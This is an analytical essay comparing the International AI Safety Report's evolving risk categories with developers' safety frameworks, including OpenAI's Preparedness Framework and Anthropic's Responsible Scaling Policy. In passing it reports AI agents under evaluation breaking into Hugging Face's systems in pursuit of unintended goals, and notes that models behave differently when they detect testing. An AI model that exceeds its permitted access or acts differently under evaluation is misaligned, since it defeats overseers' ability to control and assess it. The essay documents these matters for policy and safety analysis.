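# The International AI Safety Report and the risks that AI developers choose to track

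## The International AI Safety Report and developers' safety frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report* is a recurring review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform many kinds of task, such as the large language models behind chatbots and the software agents built on them. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and over 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, published in February 2026. It groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The companies that develop the most capable models list fewer risks in their own safety frameworks, and for each one they promise to test their models and add safeguards if the results are worrying enough. Their lists only partly match the report's. For example, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) devote a section of the latest edition to AI's effects on jobs,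 but in their summary of twelve companies' frameworks, no company lists those effects.

### Who writes the report, and who has the last word

The report began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK held at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with 29 countries and the European Union present. In the summit's statement, *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (UK government, 2023), the participants agreed to support an international review of research on the most capable AI. The UK, as host, commissioned Bengio, a Turing Award winner, to chair it. In a speech (UK government, 2023), then prime minister Rishi Sunak traced the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science.

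An interim version of the report came out in May 2024 and the first full report in January 2025, according to the UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024, updated 2025). Shorter Key Updates followed in late 2025, and the second full report in February 2026. The UK government (2025) agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they choose a long-term international home for the report. They had not done so by February 2026, when the secretariat was still in the UK AI Security Institute, a government body (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026).

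A team of over 30 people writes the text: the chair, two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl for 2026), chapter leads and specialists, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read the early drafts. Senior researchers, representatives of industry and civil society, and a government-nominated Expert Advisory Panel then review a consolidated draft. The industry reviewers include several developers with their own safety frameworks.

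*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) lists 29 countries with a nominee on the panel, plus the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The 29 countries include China but not the United States, which took part in the Bletchley summit.

None of these reviewers can veto a sentence. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel gave "technical feedback only" on the 2026 edition. The writers took up comments where they thought it appropriate and jointly had full discretion over the content, and the chair carries ultimate responsibility. The rules for the first report were more explicit. Under the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair had the final decision on the scope, choice of writers and wording, and a panel member who still disagreed at the end could ask for a footnote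 or an appendix recording the disagreement. A country's nominee on the panel therefore lends the report some standing, but the text does not represent that government's position, and the 2026 edition carries a disclaimer to this effect.

The International AI Safety Report also makes no policy recommendations, a restriction that dates from the Bletchley statement. It describes what developers do about risk and how well that seems to work, but does not recommend which risks to test for.

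### The three groups of risk

The 2026 edition is narrower in scope than the 2025 edition because it concentrates on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues sort these risks by how the harm comes about.

Malicious use covers cases "where actors deliberately use AI systems to cause harm". An everyday example is a fraudster who clones a woman's voice and phones her father to beg for money. The category also includes manipulation, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons.

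Malfunctions are cases "where AI systems fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways". They can happen without anyone intending harm. For example, a programmer asks a chatbot for code, and a flaw in that code leaks a customer's data. Most malfunctions are this ordinary, and the International AI Safety Report covers them under reliability. The category also includes the far more speculative risk of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

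The February report's assessment of loss of control already looks dated. It judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to pose such a risk. In September the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs but which has no part in the report, published a brief on an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face's systems. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio argues that three ingredients of a loss of control were present together: the agents had a goal at odds with what people intended, they were able to act on it, and their environment allowed them to do so. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

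In the report, systemic risks are those that "arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy". For example, a graduate might not find a first job as a copywriter because the firms that used to hire beginners now use a chatbot to write drafts. The harm comes from many firms making the same reasonable choice, even though no one has misused the chatbot and it works as its developer intended. The 2026 edition has two sections on systemic risks, one on labour markets and one on human autonomy, which here means people's capacity to form their own beliefs and goals and to act on them.

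Bengio and colleagues attach caveats to this scheme, including that its groups overlap, and any comparison with developers' lists should take these into account. They place manipulation under malicious use because scammers and propagandists can have an AI system write persuasive text. But a companion app tuned to keep users talking can also foster unintended dependence, which they link to human autonomy, and in a loss-of-control scenario an AI system might manipulate the people who are supposed to oversee it. Manipulation therefore appears in all three groups, so a developer that classifies it differently does not necessarily disagree with them.

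The report's groups of risks are not exhaustive, and including a risk does not imply that it is likely or severe, or that it calls for policy action. The evidence also varies. Some risks have documented victims, while others are supported only by laboratory studies, modelling and theoretical argument. The report is therefore a poor standard for judging whether a developer has been negligent. Leaving out a risk that the report includes shows a difference in coverage, but deciding whether the omission is a mistake requires a separate argument about the risk itself.

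### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a document in which a developer states which severe risks it tests its models for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of ability. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. Developers began to publish these documents in 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 developers signed voluntary commitments to publish one. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025.

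Most frameworks center on if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to take certain precautions if a model proves able to do a certain dangerous thing. Bengio and colleagues give an example concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

The commitment begins by naming a capability, which in the example is the ability to give meaningful help to novices who want to create and deploy a CBRN weapon. A description like "knows a lot about chemistry" would be useless here because it fits every good model. Developers work out the capabilities to name through threat modelling, in which they consider who might use a model to do harm and how.

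Next the developer needs an evaluation, a test of whether the model has the capability. The developer can give the model sets of difficult questions, or hire specialists to probe it for dangerous answers, which is known as red-teaming. It can also run an uplift study, which measures how much the model helps by comparing people who attempt a task with it to others who have, say, only the internet. These methods have weaknesses: test conditions differ from real use, a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

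The capability threshold is the level of ability at which the promise takes effect. The threshold in the example depends heavily on the word "meaningful", and the developer has to decide which results would count. Frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear power, so this decision involves judgement. Google's framework adds early-warning evaluations with their own alert thresholds.

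The last element is the safeguard, which in the CBRN example is the developer's promise of tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring of use. Frameworks commonly require developers to assess the risk that remains after these measures, sometimes in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in its setting.

A framework can set several thresholds for one risk. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level when it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI must then have safeguards and security controls in place. A model reaches the "Critical" level when it could open unprecedented pathways to such harm, and OpenAI promises to halt development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard.

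Developers have already acted on if-then commitments like these, even when they were not sure that a model had met the "if" condition. In 2025, several announced that a new model had triggered an early warning, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show it had crossed a threshold. They applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution.

OpenAI uses the term "tracked category" for a risk to which a framework attaches regular evaluations, a threshold and promised safeguards. The term is useful for other developers as well. The definition deliberately excludes risks that developers address only by forbidding harmful uses in their acceptable use policies and closing the accounts of people they catch committing crimes. A company may ban fraud and take the ban seriously, but fraud is still not a tracked category, because no test result on fraud would oblige the company to hold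 back a model.

### What each document is for

Bengio and colleagues write for policymakers and describe the "evidence dilemma" that governments face. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, but one that waits for proof may leave the public exposed. A survey of what researchers know and where they disagree helps governments choose, even when it covers risks that nobody can yet measure well.

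A safety framework has a narrower purpose than the report, which is to govern one company's decisions about its own models. Adding a risk to a framework therefore requires more than writing another section of the report. The developer has to design evaluations, run them on new models, and accept that a bad result may delay or prevent a release. For this reason, the developer's list is likely to be shorter even if the company agrees with the whole report.

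For the most part, a safety framework still binds a company only as a public promise, which the company would have to break in public or at least in front of its own staff. The company writes the framework and can rewrite it, and some developers have since replaced the versions that Bengio and colleagues surveyed. There are no standardised external audits, and outsiders have made few assessments of whether companies keep to their frameworks. One study of earlier voluntary commitments found that companies had fulfilled some measures better than others. The EU and California have begun to turn parts of the practice into legal requirements.

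### Two meanings of "systemic risk"

Bengio and colleagues warn in a footnote to their introduction that the EU AI Act uses the term "systemic risk" differently from their report. In the report, systemic risks result from "widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy", whereas the Act applies the term to general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm".

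The glossary distinguishes the two meanings more clearly. It defines systemic risks as those that arise from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations or the structures of society, "rather than directly from AI capabilities". It quotes the Act as defining a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Act's definition therefore concerns what a single model can do, rather than what happens when very many people use AI.

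Suppose someone with little training uses a chatbot to work out how to grow and release a dangerous pathogen. In the report, this counts as malicious use, because a person is deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. In the EU sense it is a systemic risk, because the harm could be enormous and stems from what the model can do. It is not a systemic risk in the report's sense, a standard case of which is a graduate who cannot find a first job because of AI.

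Readers who confuse the two meanings of "systemic risk" can overestimate or underestimate what developers track. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice by December 2025. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, and its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk in the EU sense. A signatory that tests its models for weapons and cyberattack risks could therefore truthfully say that it assesses them for systemic risk. A reader who knew the term only from the report would conclude that the company was studying unemployment or its users' dependence on chatbots. A European lawyer who heard that developers seldom track systemic risks, which is a fair description in the report's sense, might suppose that they were ignoring bioweapons, even though several of them strengthened their safeguards against that risk in 2025.

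## How the report's list of risks changed between 2024 and 2026

The systemic group has changed the most of the report's three groups of risk. It had six entries in May 2024 and has had two since February 2026. The malicious use group kept its four entries, though under new names, and the malfunctions group lost one of its three.

The table below lists the risk headings from the contents pages of three editions: the interim report, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024); the first full report, which the UK government published in January 2025; and the February 2026 edition by Bengio and colleagues.

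| Group | Interim report, May 2024 | First full report, January 2025 | Second full report, February 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Harm to individuals through fake content | Harm to individuals through fake content | AI-generated content and criminal activity | Renamed in 2026 |
| Malicious use | Disinformation and manipulation of public opinion | Manipulation of public opinion | Influence and manipulation | Renamed twice |
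| Malicious use | Cyber offence | Cyber offence | Cyberattacks | Renamed in 2026 |
| Malicious use | Dual use science risks | Biological and chemical attacks | Biological and chemical risks | Renamed twice |
| Malfunctions | Risks from product functionality issues | Reliability issues | Reliability challenges | Renamed twice |
| Malfunctions | Risks from bias and underrepresentation | Bias | – | Renamed in 2025, dropped in 2026 |
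| Malfunctions | Loss of control | Loss of control | Loss of control | None |
| Systemic risks | Labour market risks | Labour market risks | Labour market impacts | Renamed in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Global AI divide | Global AI R&D divide | – | Renamed in 2025, dropped in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Market concentration risks and single points of failure | Market concentration and single points of failure | – | Dropped in 2026 |
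| Systemic risks | Risks to the environment | Risks to the environment | – | Dropped in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Risks to privacy | Risks to privacy | – | Dropped in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | Copyright infringement | Risks of copyright infringement | – | Dropped in 2026 |
| Systemic risks | – | – | Risks to human autonomy | Added in 2026 |
| Outside the groups | Cross-cutting risk factors | General challenges for risk management and policymaking | Technical and institutional challenges | Moved to the risk management chapter in 2025 |
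| Outside the groups | – | Impact of open-weight general-purpose AI models on AI risks | Open-weight models | Added in 2025, moved to the risk management chapter in 2026 |

The list had thirteen risks in 2024 and 2025 and eight in 2026, not counting the last two rows, which are not risks in themselves. The 2026 report dropped six risks and added one, and none of its headings merges two earlier risks.

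### New names and what they cover

Some of the new names reflect a change of subject. Bengio assessed only biology under the broad heading "Dual use science risks" and left out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons for lack of scientific work. The January 2025 edition added chemical weapons. Radiological and nuclear weapons have never had a heading in the report, although developers often group them with chemical and biological weapons as CBRN.

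The judgement on biological weapons changed along with the name. In May 2024 Bengio found no strong evidence that existing systems made it easier to obtain pathogens than the internet already did. By the time the UK government published the full report, a general-purpose system had sometimes beaten experts with internet access at planning how to produce a biological weapon in experiments. One company had also raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium".

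The heading for cyberattacks hardly changed, but the assessment did. The interim report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, and report that criminals and state-associated groups are using such systems in their operations.

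The section on manipulation has broadened. In 2024 it concerned disinformation, which Bengio defined as false information that someone generates or spreads with intent to mislead. The report dropped "disinformation" from the section's heading in 2025 and "public opinion" in 2026. The current section also covers unintended effects, such as dependence on AI.

"Loss of control" is the only heading that stayed the same, though its definition changed. Bengio first described scenarios in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems, even when they are clearly causing harm. The January 2025 edition described "hypothetical future scenarios" in which one or more systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The 2026 summary keeps the second half of that definition but omits the words "hypothetical future".

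### Cross-cutting risk factors

The interim report put cross-cutting risk factors in a separate class from risks. Bengio defined a risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and a cross-cutting risk factor as a condition that contributes to several risks. For example, rushing a release to beat a competitor does not hurt anyone by itself, but it raises the chance that the model leaks private data and that its safeguards against weapons-related requests fail.

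Bengio listed seven technical factors:

- People use general-purpose AI in so many settings that developers cannot test them all.
- Developers understand little of how their models work internally.
- Systems can act on goals that nobody intended.
- A faulty system can reach a very large number of users quickly.
- Methods of evaluation are immature and expensive.
- Developers cannot prevent even overtly harmful behaviour in all circumstances.
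- Some developers are building agents that need less human oversight.

The report also listed four societal factors. Competition for market share weakens the incentive to spend money on reducing risk, and regulators struggle to keep up with the technology. The opacity of AI systems makes it hard to decide who is liable for harm. Tracking how models are trained, deployed and used is also very difficult.

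The January 2025 report dropped the class from its chapter on risks but moved most of the content to the chapter on risk management, under "general challenges". Parts of the text carried over almost word for word. Both editions, for example, acknowledge that computer scientists cannot guarantee that "System X will not do Y". The 2025 report combined the factors on unintended goals and overtly harmful behaviour into one challenge, and discussed tracking together with liability. It also added the concern that companies on which critical sectors depend might take excessive risks because they expect governments to rescue them.

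In 2026 the corresponding section was titled "Technical and institutional challenges". Bengio and colleagues summarise the technical challenges by saying that capabilities emerge unpredictably, the workings of models remain poorly understood, and tests do not reliably predict real-world risk. The institutional challenges are developers' reasons for keeping information to themselves and the pressure to put speed ahead of risk management.

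The 2024 report's chapter on risks listed a race between developers as one of the causes of harm. The 2026 report lists it among the things that make risk management hard, so a reader who looks only at the list of eight risks will not find it.

### Where the three groups come from

The three groups closely resemble those in a 2019 essay by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, which sorts AI risks into misuse, accidents and structural risks. The first two correspond to the report's malicious use and malfunctions. Structural risks come from the way AI changes incentives, markets or institutions. For example, two states might each rush an unproven military system into service because they fear that the other will do so first. This creates a danger even though neither state has misused its system and neither system has failed yet.

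The three groups plausibly come from the 2019 essay, but this is undocumented. Neither the interim report nor the 2026 edition cites a source where it introduces them. Dafoe is listed as an informal reviewer of the 2026 edition, but the groups were almost two years old by then, so the listing does not show where they came from.

The match is also weaker in the third group than in the other two. The race between developers is a standard example of a structural problem, but the interim report listed it as a cross-cutting factor rather than a systemic risk. The systemic group also contained problems that have an identifiable source. The first two editions classed privacy as systemic, though it includes malfunctions, such as a chatbot revealing personal information from its training data, and misuse, such as a stalker using AI to infer where someone lives.

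The systemic group seems to have served partly as a place for risks that did not fit elsewhere. The two risks that remain there, to jobs and to human autonomy, result from widespread deployment more clearly than privacy leaks did, which makes the shorter list more coherent.

### The narrowing to "emerging risks"

The writers gave several reasons for shortening the list, but coherence was not one of them. In his foreword to the edition by Bengio and colleagues, the chair writes that the narrowing followed "extensive consultation", that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a narrower scope complements other efforts, including the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The writers also cite the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which associated frontier AI with misuse, control and cybersecurity and treated fairness and privacy as part of AI's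 broader impacts.

The 2026 report's account of what it removed is incomplete. A footnote names bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of issues that the earlier edition also addressed. It does not mention market concentration or the R&D divide (the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China), although both lost their sections. In a foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, describes the 2026 report as reviewing concentration of power, but the chapter on risks has no heading for that topic.

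The consultation is difficult to judge because Bengio does not identify in the foreword whom the team consulted or what those consulted asked for. The names of the reviewers offer little evidence that developers pressed for a list of risks closer to their own. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft had already reviewed the broader edition of January 2025. OpenAI is a new reviewer in 2026, but so are several civil society organisations.

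The January 2025 edition, published by the UK government, sorted harms by how well researchers had established them. It listed scams, sexual images made without consent or depicting children, biased outputs, unreliable outputs and privacy violations as well established. If the 2026 edition aimed to concentrate on what is uncertain, it should have dropped all of these, but it dropped only bias and privacy and kept scams, sexual images and reliability. It also describes the evidence on harms from AI-generated media as robust.

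The 2025 edition called large effects on jobs, AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, and loss of control emerging risks, and all of them are still on the list. High uncertainty explains why the report kept these risks, but it does not explain which of the others were dropped.

A focus on the frontier of capabilities doesn't explain the changes to the list either. The environmental effects of AI depend heavily on the largest models. The interim report estimated that the largest training runs of 2023 each used about 40 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If that figure tripled every year, a single run at the end of the decade would use 90 terawatt-hours, more than half of what all US data centres consumed in 2022. This is an extrapolation, not a forecast, but energy use is more directly related to the frontier than companion apps are, and the new section on human autonomy covers those apps'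 effects on users.

The 2026 report still discusses electricity, in its chapter on capabilities, where Bengio and colleagues consider whether a shortage of power could slow AI development. They cite an estimate that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and a forecasting survey whose median scenario has AI using 7.4% of US electricity by the end of that year. The possible effects of power stations on the climate are now outside the report's scope.

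The last reason was that the UN panel would cover the wider field, but the panel had not yet published a report when the edition appeared in February 2026. Its first report came out in July. During those five months, a policymaker who wanted an up-to-date international review of AI and bias, for example, had to go back to the January 2025 edition.

The 2026 report covers fewer risks than the 2025 report but, judging by the contents pages, does not seem to cover each in more depth. The thirteen risks of 2025 took up 87 pages, nearly seven each, and the eight of 2026 take up 51, a little over six each. The section on labour markets went from nine pages to five. The two editions are laid out differently, so this is only a rough comparison, but much of the space saved by covering fewer risks made the report shorter.

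The risks that developers track make up a larger share of the 2026 list than of the earlier ones. Developers' safety frameworks most often cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and, under various names, loss of control. These accounted for three of the thirteen entries in 2024 and 2025, and three of the eight in 2026. Including manipulation, which some developers track, the share rises from four of thirteen to four of eight.

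The proportion of the report's risks that the frameworks also cover rose only because other risks were removed from the report's list. The shared risks were there from the start, and the one new entry, human autonomy, makes the list less like the frameworks. The change is therefore not evidence that developers have adopted more of the report's risks or that the report's writers have borrowed from developers. However, a comparison based on the 2026 edition will make the frameworks look more complete than the same comparison would have a year earlier.

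### The objection that the report is too technical

A different objection came from Delft University of Technology within days of the first full report. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, Dobbe (2025) argued that the report's writers treat safety mainly as a technical problem with technical remedies, when neither AI systems nor safety can be understood in technical terms alone.

Dobbe writes from the tradition of system safety, a branch of engineering that has dealt with hazards in software-based systems for decades. In this tradition, safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, the people it affects and the organisation around them. For example, a hospital might use a language model to summarise patients' notes. Testers can measure how often the summaries contain mistakes, but whether a mistake injures a patient also depends on whether the doctor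 has time to read the original notes and whether the hospital has cut staff because it trusts the model.

Dobbe distinguishes reliability from safety. A model that rarely makes mistakes can still be dangerous in a badly organised hospital ward, and an error-prone one can do little harm if somebody checks everything it produces. He concludes that safety has to be designed into the whole system, not just the model, and his brief calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron.

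Dobbe's second complaint applies directly to the table above. He thinks the report presents its lists of risks without considering how complete they are or explaining how the writers chose them. He is encouraged that the report mentions system safety at the start of its chapter on risk management, but regrets that the executive summary does not mention it.

The report's technical emphasis was partly a stated limit of its scope. In the interim report, Bengio left political, legal and social interventions out of the chapter on reducing risk, but called them equally important and wrote that "no technical solutions are implemented in a vacuum". The ban on policy recommendations also makes it awkward for the writers to dwell on remedies that only governments can supply. This is a fair defence against the charge that they overlooked such interventions, but it does not fully answer Dobbe, who thinks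 it is a mistake to treat the technical part as something that can be studied separately and supplemented later.

The 2026 edition moves partly towards Dobbe's position. The risk management chapter is no longer called "Technical approaches to risk management", and Bengio and colleagues now include a section on building societal resilience. Societal resilience is a society's ability to absorb and recover from harm that safeguards fail to prevent, for instance through stronger critical infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. Dobbe was an informal reviewer of the edition, but his influence on any particular passage is not documented.

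The International AI Safety Report responds less well to criticism of the lists themselves. It now states that its chapter on risks is not an exhaustive survey, which addresses the criticism about completeness. But it explains little about how its writers chose the eight entries, beyond mentioning consultation. The narrower list also leaves out bias, the environment and the global divide in AI research, which have largely institutional and economic causes. The list therefore lost some of its social content, even as the chapter on managing risks became less technical.

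### The UN panel's broader catalogue

The dropped subjects now have a possible home at the UN. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* appeared on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel consists of independent scientists and experts from all five UN regions, and its remit takes in the opportunities of AI as well as the risks. It arranges its findings in seven domains:

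- AI science, advances and trajectories
- Societal applications: science, health, education and agriculture
- Economic implications
- Security, systems and environmental implications
- Human rights, information and democracy
- Cultural and individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- Management, governance and reliability

These are subject areas, not types of harm, so they do not correspond to malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Of the six risks that the International AI Safety Report dropped, only the environment is listed by name. Bias and privacy would fit under human rights, and market concentration and the R&D divide under economic implications. Copyright could fit under either economics or culture.

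The two catalogues also overlap. The panel's list includes reliability and autonomy, the one subject that Bengio and colleagues added in 2026. If the narrowing was meant to avoid duplication, it only partly succeeded. The central messages overlap too. The panel warns that AI's capabilities are growing faster than safeguards can follow, and that policymakers who wait for clear evidence may act too late. The second warning is close to the "evidence dilemma", a recurring theme of the International AI Safety Report since its 2025 edition.

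The next annual report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is to inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. The panel has also promised thematic briefs on fast-moving issues. These could be useful for frontier risks too, because the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report covers only evidence published before December 2025.

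## Whether developers cite the report and where their lists match it

Anthropic's safety framework of July 2026 does not mention the International AI Safety Report, and neither do OpenAI's frameworks of April 2025 and May 2026. The two companies' lists of risks overlap with the report's, mainly on biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and, in OpenAI's case, cyberattacks. But both companies had a framework before the interim report came out in May 2024, so the overlap alone does not show that they took anything from the report.

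### Whom the companies cite instead

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version, numbered 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose second version dates from 15 April 2025, describes the company's own approach to the most severe risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company complies with new laws in California and the EU. It calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of OpenAI's approach.

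None of these three documents contains the phrases "International AI Safety Report" or "International Scientific Report" (from the interim edition's title), or the name Bengio. A full report was already available to cite each time, since OpenAI updated the Preparedness Framework three months after the first full report and the other two documents came out three and five months after the second.

This result applies only to these three documents. It does not show whether Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or xAI cite the report in their frameworks, or whether any developer cites it in a system card, which describes a new model and its test results.

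OpenAI credits others in several places where it could naturally have named the report, so the missing citation means more than it would if OpenAI cited nobody. In one footnote, it says that Meta's framework partly informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track. In another, it notes that two of its internal reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards, parallel those in Anthropic's policy. In the newer framework, OpenAI names two general standards for managing AI risk, ISO 42001 and the framework of the US standards agency NIST. It also credits METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with first proposing responsible scaling policies.

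Anthropic refers to outside work much less often. It borrows a security level from the research organisation RAND, and it mentions California's law mainly to explain that its own use of "catastrophic risk" does not follow the statute. Anthropic's failure to mention the report is weaker evidence than OpenAI's because one would not expect many references in Anthropic's policy.

Anthropic's change log is more useful because it covers every version since September 2023 and often gives a reason for a change, such as a testing schedule that was too tight or a threshold that proved hard to define. On its web page listing the versions, Anthropic (2026) also credits readers who found two passages unclear. Anthropic does not credit the report with any of the changes.

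A search for names finds only the influence a company acknowledges. OpenAI writes that "relevant publications from external researchers" contributed to its 2025 update but doesn't say which ones, so the report could be among them. Employees may also have read the report and changed their minds about a risk without recording why.

### The lists side by side

Bengio and colleagues summarise the frameworks of twelve companies as of late 2025. The table below compares the lists of seven of these companies with the eight risks in the 2026 edition. The columns for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the documents described above. The other five come from that summary, so they will be out of date wherever a company has since changed its list.

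"Yes" means the company lists the risk, or something close to it, as a separate category. A dash means it does not, although it may still address the risk in a usage policy or as part of another category.

| Risk in the 2026 report | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and criminal activity | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
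| Influence and manipulation | – | Listed, no thresholds | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Cyberattacks | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reliability challenges | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Partly (advanced autonomy) | Partly (automated AI research) | Yes |
| Labour market impacts | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
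| Risks to human autonomy | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |

Four of the eight rows are empty. Of the 21 full or partial matches, 19 concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The other two concern manipulation, which Google DeepMind lists as a form of misuse and OpenAI lists only in the framework it wrote for regulators.

The dash for xAI on fraud is a matter of judgement. xAI's category is malicious use in general, "including" CBRN and cyber weapons, which could be read broadly to cover fraud. However, nothing in the summary indicates that xAI sets a threshold for fraud.

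The Anthropic column differs most from the 2025 summary, which had cyber operations "under assessment" at the company. In version 3.4, Anthropic has four thresholds, and none is for cyberattacks:

- help for people with basic technical training who want to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help for well-resourced teams that want to develop new ones
- misaligned AI systems (systems whose goals differ from what people intended) in high-stakes settings
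- automated research and development (R&D), which for now means research on AI itself

Cyberattacks are not a tracked category under this Anthropic policy, because no level of hacking ability triggers a promised safeguard. Anthropic may still address them in other ways. The company writes that its policy concentrates on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and that it deals with other concerns through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

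A "yes" in Anthropic's column also indicates a weaker commitment than it would have in 2025. The company now separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following the recommendations unilaterally. For known kinds of weapons, it promises to keep protections at least as strong as its current ones. For misaligned systems, it mainly promises to report every three to six months on the systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall level of risk. It expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry in both cases but does not guarantee it.

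The pattern is much the same for all twelve companies in the 2025 summary. Eleven listed biological weapons, and eleven listed some form of cyberattack, counting Anthropic's assessment and Cohere's entry on malware. Nine listed loss of control, autonomous operation or automated AI research. Three listed manipulation or persuasion. Only Cohere listed risks close to those in the report's sections on criminal content and reliability, and its examples included child sexual exploitation and insecure code. None of the companies listed job losses or risks to human autonomy.

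Bengio and colleagues note that the frameworks place less emphasis on "some prominent risks", such as unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent. The report covers such images in its section on AI-generated content and crime.

Six of the twelve companies also listed automated AI research or self-improvement, which has never had its own heading among the report's risks, so they could not have taken it from those headings. The 2026 edition's discussion of how fast capabilities might improve by 2030 includes the possibility that AI systems could speed up AI research. OpenAI treats this possibility as a source of severe harm because new capabilities and risks could then appear faster than its oversight could identify them.

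### How much a shared heading covers

A shared heading often means different things in the frameworks and the report, partly because the companies are concerned only with very large-scale harm. OpenAI designed the Preparedness Framework for harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Frontier Governance Framework has a much lower threshold, which includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. Anthropic gives existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples of what it calls catastrophic.

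The report sets no such minimum scale of harm. Suppose a gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network and extorts $2 million. Under the report, this is a cyberattack like any other. For OpenAI, it is far below the scale of harm that either framework is meant to address, though the model's role might be a warning about what the model can do.

The closest match is on biological and chemical weapons, where both companies describe two stages, the earlier of which concerns people with little expertise. OpenAI asks whether a model gives "novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because a new model may help only slightly more than last year's model even when both help far more than a search engine. Anthropic asks nearly the same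 question about people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree.

The later stage concerns new weapons. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold applies if a model enables an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the pathogens that US health authorities rank as most dangerous, or can carry out the full process of making a biological threat without human intervention. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team developing weapons with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19 could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

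The report has no heading for radiological and nuclear weapons, and the companies' lists have recently moved closer to the report on this point. In the 2025 summary, Anthropic's list covered CBRN weapons as a whole, but the company's current thresholds name only chemical and biological weapons. In April 2025, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list of subjects for further research. It explained that much of the necessary knowledge is classified and that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

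The interim report left these weapons out because there was too little scientific work on them. OpenAI may have narrowed its list for a related reason, without either list influencing the other. Both need evidence, and there is little public evidence on whether a chatbot would help someone build a nuclear weapon.

OpenAI, like Bengio and colleagues, is concerned about the balance between cyberattackers and defenders, which the report describes as uncertain. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale operations, for instance by automating an entire attack on a reasonably well-defended target. It reaches the much higher "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The report covers these possibilities as well as much less advanced uses, such as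 criminals having a model write malicious code.

Developers' lists match the report least closely on loss of control. The report defines loss of control by its outcome, but developers cannot wait until that outcome happens to measure it, so their frameworks cover abilities and situations that might lead to it.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks one such ability, self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level when it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. One sign of the "Critical" level is that a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024, and this pace lasts for several months.

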